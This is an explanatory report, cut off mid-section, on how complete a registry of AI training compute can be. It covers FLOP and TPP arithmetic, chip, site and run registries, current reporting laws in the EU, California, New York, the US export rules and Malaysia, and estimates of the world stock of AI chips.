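# How Complete Can a Registry of AI Training Compute Be?

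## What is a registry of AI training compute, and when is it complete?

A registry of AI training compute is an official record of the specialised chips developers use to train AI models, the data centres that house those chips, or the training runs themselves. "Compute" means computing power, and people use the word for both hardware and the work it does. Strictly, training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. No worldwide registry exists, but several laws require companies to report some of the information it would contain, and researchers have published designs for fuller registries since 2023.

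An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Some gaming computers also contain fast processors. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes AI chips from these by how quickly the chips can exchange data with one another. This speed matters because a large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many chips that must repeatedly exchange results. A group of chips that works as one system is called a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) applies the term even to chips in different places, though most clusters are inside a single large data centre, where communication is most efficient.

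In a training run, a cluster of chips processes text, images or other data and slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, at each step. A run takes thousands or millions of steps over weeks or months. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a study of what governments might record about models, estimates that a frontier model is trained on tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. When the run ends, the same chips can serve the finished model to users or do other work, such as climate simulation.

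Regulators are interested in hardware because it is hard to copy. Anyone can duplicate a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object with an owner and a location. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that, as of 2023, had production technology fine enough to make one.

Officials and researchers want a record for different reasons, which call for different information. One reason is export control. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. An export official wants to know who has a given chip and where it is, and cares less about what it computes.

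A safety regulator has nearly the opposite interest. Some rules attach duties to models whose training compute passes a set figure, so a regulator applying them needs to know about training runs. The rationale is that more compute tends to mean a more capable model. Sastry and colleagues think compute is a good rough proxy for capability in general-purpose frontier systems but a poor one in some narrow systems.

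A treaty is also possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power check the notification before they grant access. The Board adds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Parties to a treaty would need to know about both chips and training runs, and would want some assurance that nothing important is missing from the record.

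### Units, and one conversion

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is measured in FLOP, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Converting a rule from one unit to the other requires specifying a length of time.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The world's stock includes many chip models, so analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents, in which a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts of electrical power.

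US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For an H100, that is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for chips working faster on shorter numbers, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires an export licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that offer certain foreign companies, including Chinese ones, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of remote computing. At 16,000 TPP per chip, that is 750 H100s, which matches the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays from the news site TechCrunch.

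To get from a stock of chips to training compute takes two more numbers, the duration of the run and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run really gets out of it. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Take 1,000 H100s that run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

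For comparison, Shavit lists PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, at 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The example cluster would do that much computation in about 74 days. Later sections use the same assumptions (10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, 40% utilisation, 90 days) unless they give others.

The 40% is a working figure, and the result is proportional to it. Using 30% gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 50% gives 3.9 × 10²⁴. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed. This is the cautious assumption for an inspector because a cheat might fit a forbidden run onto as few chips as possible.

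The same calculation can be done in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The example uses 2.16 million chip-hours, each yielding about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run's size is only loosely tied to the size of its cluster, since in principle 10,000 chips could do the same job in nine days and 100 chips could do it in about two and a half years.

### Three kinds of registry

A chip registry lists individual chips with their owners and, in most designs, their locations. It could identify chips by the unique numbers that manufacturers already mark on them, which are fairly hard to remove, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. A regulator can use the list to add up each owner's computing power. If owners report every time they move a chip, the regulator can also group the chips by address to get a list of sites.

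The regulator learns only an upper limit on how much training a company's registered chips could have done. A company with 1,000 H100s cannot have trained a model of 10²⁵ FLOP on them in 90 days, even at full utilisation. Within that limit, the chips may have been used for one large model or many small projects, or stood idle. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development takes place on rented chips, so the registry often lists a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and not the developer who trained the model. The company in the example could also have rented another 10,000 chips from somebody else.

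A site registry lists data centres or clusters, typically with an operator, an address and a power capacity. Power capacity limits the number of chips to roughly a thousand H100s per megawatt, but a site may hold fewer, or none. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of existing data centres are likely to hold AI chips. An operator can also move chips out of a building without any change to the building's entry.

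A site does not correspond to a training run either. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each that together train one model, at a cost perhaps 30% above that of a single cluster. They conclude that a treaty between rivals would do better to track chips than buildings. I don't assess that conclusion here, but it rests on a weaker point, that an inspector with a list of buildings still has to find out what is inside them.

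A run registry records who trained what, when, and with how many FLOP. Its entries give a lower limit on the developer's hardware use. If a developer reports a run of 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days, the run kept about 1,000 H100s busy for that time. The regulator cannot tell from the entry whether the same developer had another 5,000 chips working on something unreported. The regulator also may not learn where the declared chips were located. *AI Model Registries* warns that publishing locations could expose data centres to sabotage, espionage or physical attack, and expects developers to resist sharing them.

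Upper limits from chips and lower limits from runs are more useful when compared. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 H100s reports runs that took 1.5 million chip-hours in those 90 days. The chips could have supplied 2.16 million, which leaves 660,000 chip-hours to be explained. We need both lists to find that gap.

### Correct, complete, and how much of the world

Suppose a company owns 500 H100s in a data centre and another 500 in a rented hall in another town. It registers only those in the data centre. An inspector visits the data centre, compares every serial number with the list and finds no error. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out half of the chips the company should have declared.

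A registry can also be complete but inaccurate. If a company registers 1,000 chips, sells 200 and forgets to update its entry, the registry includes every chip the company owns, but it also lists 200 that the company has sold.

An inspector can test a registry's correctness by drawing entries at random and checking them in person. These checks cannot reveal chips missing from the registry, so testing completeness requires evidence from elsewhere. Shavit asks for both correctness and completeness when he writes that a verifier must know which chips an owner has and that no secret stockpiles exist. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about enforcement, noting that inspectors who cannot find hidden facilities monitor only the compute that its owners choose to show.

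Completeness depends on what the rules require. If a country registers only clusters above 10,000 chips and every owner of such a cluster complies, its registry is complete, however many chips sit in smaller clusters. A separate measure, coverage, takes in those chips as well. Coverage is the share of existing compute that the registry truthfully records, in H100-equivalents:

coverage = compute correctly recorded ÷ all compute that exists

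The numerator of this fraction comes from the registry, once inspectors have removed the false entries, but the denominator, the world's total stock, has to be estimated from other sources. Suppose a registry lists 800,000 H100-equivalents. Coverage is 80% if the world has 1 million and 50% if it has 1.6 million, and the registry looks the same in both cases. Even with a decent outside estimate, such as 1 million give or take 20%, coverage could be anywhere from 67% to 100%.

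Production figures are the obvious source for the denominator. Shavit thinks it may be fairly easy to count new cutting-edge chips at the factories, but past production is harder to count. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing chips, only public estimates, many of them very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one such estimate, by the research group Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Total production also differs from the current stock, since some chips fail and owners scrap them.

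The estimate of the world stock should also be independent of the registry's own data. If both come from chipmakers' sales reports, any chip that a maker leaves out is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage comes out near 100%. Coverage also depends on the definition of an AI chip. A regulator who drops older models from the definition can raise or lower coverage even if no chips change hands.

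### The early proposals

Shavit's 2023 paper contains one of the earliest detailed designs, a "chip owner directory". An international group of governments would fill it by following each chip from the factory to its final owner, and the last holder would be responsible for any chips that went missing on the way. The *Asterisk* essay of the same year combines a chip registry with a run registry, in which anyone with a large number of chips would register training runs in advance. Sastry and colleagues describe an international ledger to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer.

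The research group Convergence Analysis proposed a registry for the United States alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, would require the registration of high-end AI chips and reports of their transfer. Convergence Analysis thought the registration of new chips would be easy to enforce, because two or three American vendors dominated sales. It expected trouble with transfers between two foreign companies, because US law had no precedent for requiring such reports. In another early design, an international non-profit would keep the register of chips and owners, logging each chip at manufacture and then every sale, rental and scrapping. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) starts further up the supply chain, with chipmakers reporting how much they produce and where it goes. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs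 and customs papers.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated chip registries as feasible only in the near term, and rated only trade data analysis as ready for governments to deploy immediately. Most of these designs work best for chips that have not left the factory. Shavit concedes that governments may be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023.

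## Which registration and reporting duties exist today?

The reporting laws now in force fall into two groups with little overlap. Laws in the European Union, California and New York apply to companies that train very large models. US export rules and Malaysia's permits apply to chips, mostly those that cross a border. None of these laws requires every owner of AI chips to report what it owns. The 2023 US executive order that came closest to requiring this lasted less than fifteen months.

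### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained two reporting duties relevant to a registry, one for training runs and one for hardware.

A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

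On paper, then, the US government was to receive both run entries and site entries, which it could have compared. But the two thresholds did not match. Assuming 40% utilisation for 90 days, as before, about 32,000 H100s are enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could therefore have to report its training run when the cluster's owner did not have to report the cluster.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports routine. Each quarter, companies would have notified BIS of any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and BIS would then have sent them questions. A company that had notified BIS once would have kept filing for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new, so that officials could tell a company with nothing to report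 from one that had stopped answering. The Defense Production Act set modest penalties of a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department had also proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their machines to train certain large models. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No federal law has since restored a general duty to report training runs.

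### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the run-based laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the European market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite meeting the threshold.

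This is a one-off notice for each model, with no quarterly or annual return, and it need not list the chips or data centres. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers training compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation duty also applies to models below 10²⁵ FLOP, but free and open-source models are exempt unless they count as systemic risks.

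The Act excludes models built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and generally excludes models that a developer uses only for research before any release. The duty to notify also depends on where the developer sells the model, so a company that trains a large model in Texas and sells it only in Asia does not have to notify the EU. This is a serious gap for a registry of the world's training compute, because where a model is sold doesn't change how much compute was used to train it.

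The duty to notify dates from August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce it are newer. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the Act, the higher figure applies.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Neither set, as described, was about training compute.

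The second set is still informative about how companies treat a reporting duty before anyone enforces it. More than 30 of them had not published a required summary, and the Office could count them because anyone can check whether a summary is missing. A missing notification is harder to find, because the Office must first suspect that a model crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, and its best evidence would be the provider's own documentation. The law does punish both kinds of failure, and according to Mondaq, providers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

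The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published a list so far, though the lack of news about one is weak evidence. Without the list, outsiders cannot compare the notified models with their own estimates of which models passed the threshold.

### California and New York

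California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning towards the total. The heavier duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

A covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

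None of these documents has to include the amount of compute used in a run. An official who knows that a company is covered can infer only that at least one of its models exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold for coverage, not how many did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Unlike California, New York will require large developers to register with the state, starting in November 2026. The register will list companies, not individual training runs or chips. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Accredited universities are exempt for their research.

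The two state laws would not cover a developer with $400 million in revenue for most purposes, and would not cover any training run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The European duty covers both cases if the developer sells in Europe.

### Chips abroad: the American remote-access rule

The most detailed duties on hardware come from the export rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026. It responds to a gap in the older controls, under which Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

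The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the licence requirement to chips for foreign data centres that serve companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. (The text uses the term "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence, following an executive order on terminology.)

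BIS does not translate the trigger of 12 million TPP into hardware, but The National Law Review does. TPP counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, which gives the H100 an exact value of 15,832, slightly under the rounded 16,000 used earlier:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which are rated at 54,000 TPP each. The new rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced. That scheme would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

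By the standards of the run-based laws, 758 H100s is a small amount of hardware. On the working assumptions, they would take a little over a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. The cluster threshold in the 2023 order was about 130 times their computing capacity.

An operator cannot avoid the 12 million TPP threshold by dividing chips among several buildings, because it applies across "linked data centres". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Two halls with 400 H100s each would count as having 800 if the operator runs them that way.

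It is less clear whether to add different customers' compute together, for example when two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger in terms of a single company and advises operators to track compute for each customer group, but BIS's own summary uses the plural "companies". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists how aggregation works among the points industry should consider commenting on before 19 January 2027.

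BIS now reads an older control, from 2023, as applying wherever a restricted company has remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 700 of them to one Chinese company, those chips total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the new trigger. But they provide 70% of the site's computing power, so the older control applies under BIS's reading.

#### Checks on customers

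An exporter needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under export law includes awareness of a high probability of that use. Under the new rule, the exporter must obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

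This way of handling non-response is unusual and, for a registry, fairly promising. A data centre that declines to answer may not get its chips, whereas in the EU a provider that fails to notify may go unnoticed. However, the information goes to the supplier, and BIS sees it only when it asks or when someone applies for a licence.

The checks also have to cover more than the company that signs the contract. Holland & Knight point out that the rule covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models on behalf of a company inside them. A data centre may struggle to establish this, because an ordinary rental contract names the customer but not necessarily the company the customer works for.

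A data centre that passes the threshold after its chips have arrived needs authorisation at that point. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the owner had no part in the original sale. Sites that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

#### Monthly reports

The rule contains a second duty that looks more like registration. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A recipient there with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent needs no licence if BIS receives monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, where only certain preapproved entities are exempt.

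The reports identify the parties, the type of product, the quantity and the processing performance, and are due by the first business day of the following month, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Accounts differ on who files them. Katten's article assigns the duty to the American recipients in its opening summary but to the exporter in its body. Legal 500 and Morrison Foerster both assign it to the exporter, or to whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips, which seems correct.

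An exporter knows what it shipped, but not necessarily what the recipient did with the chips six months later. If an American cloud company imports 1,000 H100s into Malaysia, BIS should learn of the delivery the next month, but it will not learn from that report how many of the chips still work in 2029 or who rents them.

BIS gets a record of use in one case. The new licence requirement exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users. To use the exemption, according to Katten, the supplier has to report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. Systems that generate text, images or code do not qualify.

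#### Who falls outside, and whether the rule will hold

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, since chips that stay in the country are not exports. According to the National Law Review, it also does not cover computing power rented from a US site, even when the customer is Chinese. This leaves a very large stock of chips with no federal reporting duty. Deliveries to Germany, for example, do not require a monthly report either, and they need no licence if the data centre there has no restricted customers above the threshold. The rule also omits chips outside US export controls, including those that Chinese firms design and make in China.

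Violators face the usual penalties of US export law. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

Lawyers have doubts about part of the rule. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS maintains that the 2023 control always covered remote use, and encourages companies that read it more narrowly to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. If a court agreed with the critics, exporters' duty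 to check customers could probably survive in some form, because BIS's power over chip shipments is not in dispute. Its legal claim to power over a data centre that ships nothing is weaker.

### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosure

Malaysia is the clearest case of a host country trying to find out what its data centres hold. In July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, with 30 days' notice, for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. This creates a record of chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not of chips that arrive and stay.

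A planned law would fill part of this gap. The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they import. He later clarified that the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The minister's statements gave no minimum size or penalty.

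Covering only American-controlled chips suits a government that wants to avoid trouble with Washington, but it suits a compute registry less well, because a site could fill a hall with Chinese chips and not have to declare any of them. A count of imports might also miss chips that an operator buys second-hand inside Malaysia, unless the final text covers such sales.

Johari acknowledged that his ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. For now, a foreign supplier that has done the American customer checks may know more about a Malaysian data centre than the Malaysian government does.

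In a colocation data centre, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. Tan also said that such landlords may have limited visibility over who ultimately uses the computing power, according to The Jakarta Post. Disclosure law cannot easily remove that limit. A landlord can read the electricity meter, so it can answer one of the two planned questions truthfully, but it may have to rely on tenants for the number of chips. A law that puts the duty only on the building's operator could therefore produce honest but inaccurate returns. A duty on tenants would reach people with better knowledge, but tenants are much easier to overlook than buildings.

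Malaysia has a lot at stake, since data centres made up 35.2% of the investment it approved between January and September 2026. A police investigation also concerns the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

### Europe's register of data-centre energy use

The European Union already has a working register of data centres, though it was set up for energy policy. The revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand to report each site's energy use, water use, waste heat and similar figures every year. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Member states set the penalties. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

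At roughly a thousand H100s per megawatt, 500 kilowatts could power about 500 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to include quite small AI sites. The reports do not list chips, and it is hard to tell from them whether a site runs a bank's ordinary servers or a cluster that trains language models. The Commission publishes totals by country and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

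Reporting in the first round was far from complete, even though the information was fairly harmless and most of it came from meters and utility bills. One reason was that the first deadline came before member states had to finish writing the directive into national law. The exact response rate is uncertain because the returns do not show how many eligible sites failed to file. Eligible sites are thus hard to count even though they are large, stationary buildings connected to the electricity grid. Chips are harder to count, so the first round of a chip registry would probably be no more complete without strong enforcement.

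### Cost and secrecy

Companies object to these duties mainly because they cost money and expose business secrets. On cost, Holland & Knight expects the American rule to put a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud companies. Katten, for example, advises operators to screen the owners behind each customer, write audit and termination rights into contracts, and keep a running total of the compute each customer group uses across linked sites. It also recommends that lenders run their own export checks before financing a data centre.

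Most of this work goes into finding out about other people. The monthly reports should take much less work, because an exporter already has the product, quantity and buyer on its invoice. Declaring one's own chips is more like filing those reports. The number of companies affected also depends on the threshold. BIS expected no more than about 15 to qualify under its 2024 proposal. A high threshold therefore addresses the objection about cost but reduces coverage. A low threshold brings in small operators, who have fewer lawyers and are more likely to file late or make mistakes.

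There is no bill yet, but one analyst, Tan, expected the new regulations to bring closer scrutiny and perhaps delay some projects in Malaysia, without fundamentally changing demand for data centres.

The secrecy objection is stronger. A competitor could use a list of customers to decide whom to approach, and could estimate from a developer's chip count roughly what the developer could train next. Precise locations could also help a saboteur, according to the 2024 study of model registries. To address secrecy concerns, Tan proposed a secure, confidential channel to the authorities. Both European schemes work partly this way, since the AI Act protects trade secrets and the energy register publishes country totals.

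Confidential filing keeps companies' information from competitors, but it also prevents journalists, researchers and rival companies from pointing out data centres that are missing from the registry. The regulator then has to search for omissions itself. The regulator could compromise by publishing the names of those who have filed and keeping the contents of the filings private, much as the AI Act's list of models would do. Some companies would object even to that, since the existence of a large cluster can be commercially sensitive before its owner announces it.

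Confidentiality also does not help when the person filing does not know the answer. The Malaysian landlord, for example, could file confidentially and still not know what the tenant's machines compute.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who reports, and what | Threshold | How often | Penalty | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers: training, weights, test results. Cluster owners: location and computing power | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological data); cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Quarterly, under the 2024 proposal | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the proposal | Smaller runs and clusters |
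| EU AI Act | Providers: that a model meets the threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | Once per model, within two weeks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Models not sold in the EU; purely military models |
| California SB 53 | Developers: transparency reports, incidents, risk summaries; no compute figure | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | At release; incidents within 15 days; risk summaries normally quarterly | Up to $1 million per violation | Smaller runs; smaller companies for most duties |
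| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers: company registration, incidents | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Registration from November 2026; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Smaller runs and companies; university research |
| US remote-access licence | Exporters and foreign data centres: licence application, backed by customer checks | More than 12 million TPP (758 H100s) for restricted companies | Before shipment or change of use | Export-law fines; prison for wilful violations | US data centres; sites without restricted customers; chips outside US control |
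| US monthly reports | Exporters: parties, products, quantities, TPP | Advanced chips for US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Monthly | Export-law fines; prison for wilful violations | Deliveries to other countries |
| Malaysian permit (July 2025) | Exporters and shippers: chips leaving or passing through | High-performance AI chips of US origin | Per shipment, 30 days ahead | Under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Chips that stay in Malaysia; non-US chips |
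| Malaysian disclosure law (planned) | Data centres: electricity use, GPUs imported | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | GPUs outside US export controls |
| EU energy register | Data-centre operators: energy, water, waste heat; no chips | 500 kilowatts | Yearly | Set by member states | Smaller sites; defence and civil protection |

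## How many AI chips exist, and how many can be traced?

None of the duties now in force produces a world total of AI chips against which to measure a registry's coverage. The fullest public estimate, by Epoch AI, is about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch has separate datasets on who sells, owns, houses and uses AI chips. It has no list of individual chips and works mostly from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates.

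### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. It reports the revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data describes how the researchers split that revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divide each part by an average price. The result depends heavily on the price. For the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), Epoch estimates revenue of about $126 billion:

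$126 billion ÷ $30,000 per chip ≈ 4.2 million chips

$126 billion ÷ $25,000 per chip ≈ 5.0 million chips

Figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025 provide a check on Epoch's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation by October, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is good for an outside estimate. However, the Hopper figures match partly because the researchers raised their price assumptions after a corrected version of the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data.

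Other makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue, around $12 billion in 2025. It then divides that by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

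Such estimates can be far off. In early January 2026, Epoch thought Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main AI chip at the time, based on scaling up its estimates for two large sites. In February, Amazon announced 1.4 million, and Epoch cut its figure. In January, Epoch had also raised its estimate of Google's TPU computing power by 36% after experts commented on which TPU models Google had been buying and when.

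Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals, where possible, for its estimates for particular chips and periods. Most run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. Some of the errors cancel when Epoch adds the estimates together, but an error common to many of them, such as a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices, does not.

The total counts Nvidia chips from 2022 onward and other makers' chips from later start dates, including chips that owners have since retired. It excludes unsold inventory, of which Nvidia alone held $21 billion at the end of 2025.

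### The latest total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a stock of about 20 million. Much of the increase probably came from another quarter of sales. Voronoi's *Ranked* attributes 2.96 million H100-equivalents to Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the shipments it includes, which implies a total of about 4.5 million for that quarter.

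At the end of July 2026, The New York Times, as quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, still cited Epoch for "about 20 million A.I. chips", which was almost certainly too low by then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, makers shipped about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million by the end of September.

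This is an extrapolation, not a count by Epoch. One part of it can be checked against Epoch's estimates. The same growth rate gives 1.9 million H100-equivalents of TPUs for the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch estimates 2 million.

Such growth quickly makes a registry out of date. If every owner had registered every chip at the end of 2025 and then filed nothing for nine months, coverage would have fallen from 100% to a little under half. The figures below are for the end of 2025 unless otherwise dated, because Epoch's published estimates of ownership and use are for that date.

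### Chips or H100-equivalents?

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten divided Epoch's total by owner:

| Owner | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China as a whole | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other or unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

They call the units "chips", as The New York Times did, but the units are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The shares match Epoch's shares of computing power, including "just over 5%" for China. The Chinese figure is also too small to be a number of physical chips. Analysts think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, in 2024 alone. Huawei made about 450,000 chips that year and, on the lowest estimate, 200,000 in 2025, which brings the total to about 1.65 million from these sources alone.

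The difference between H100-equivalents and physical chips matters for a chip registry, which counts physical chips. A table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100s into 46,554 H100-equivalents, so each A100 counts as about a third of an H100. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system counts as about 2.5 H100s. One million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be 400,000 Blackwells or more than 3 million A100s, and an inspector would search for them differently in each case.

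Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines the unit by the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, or 16-bit operations if it cannot work with 8-bit numbers.

### From sold to owned

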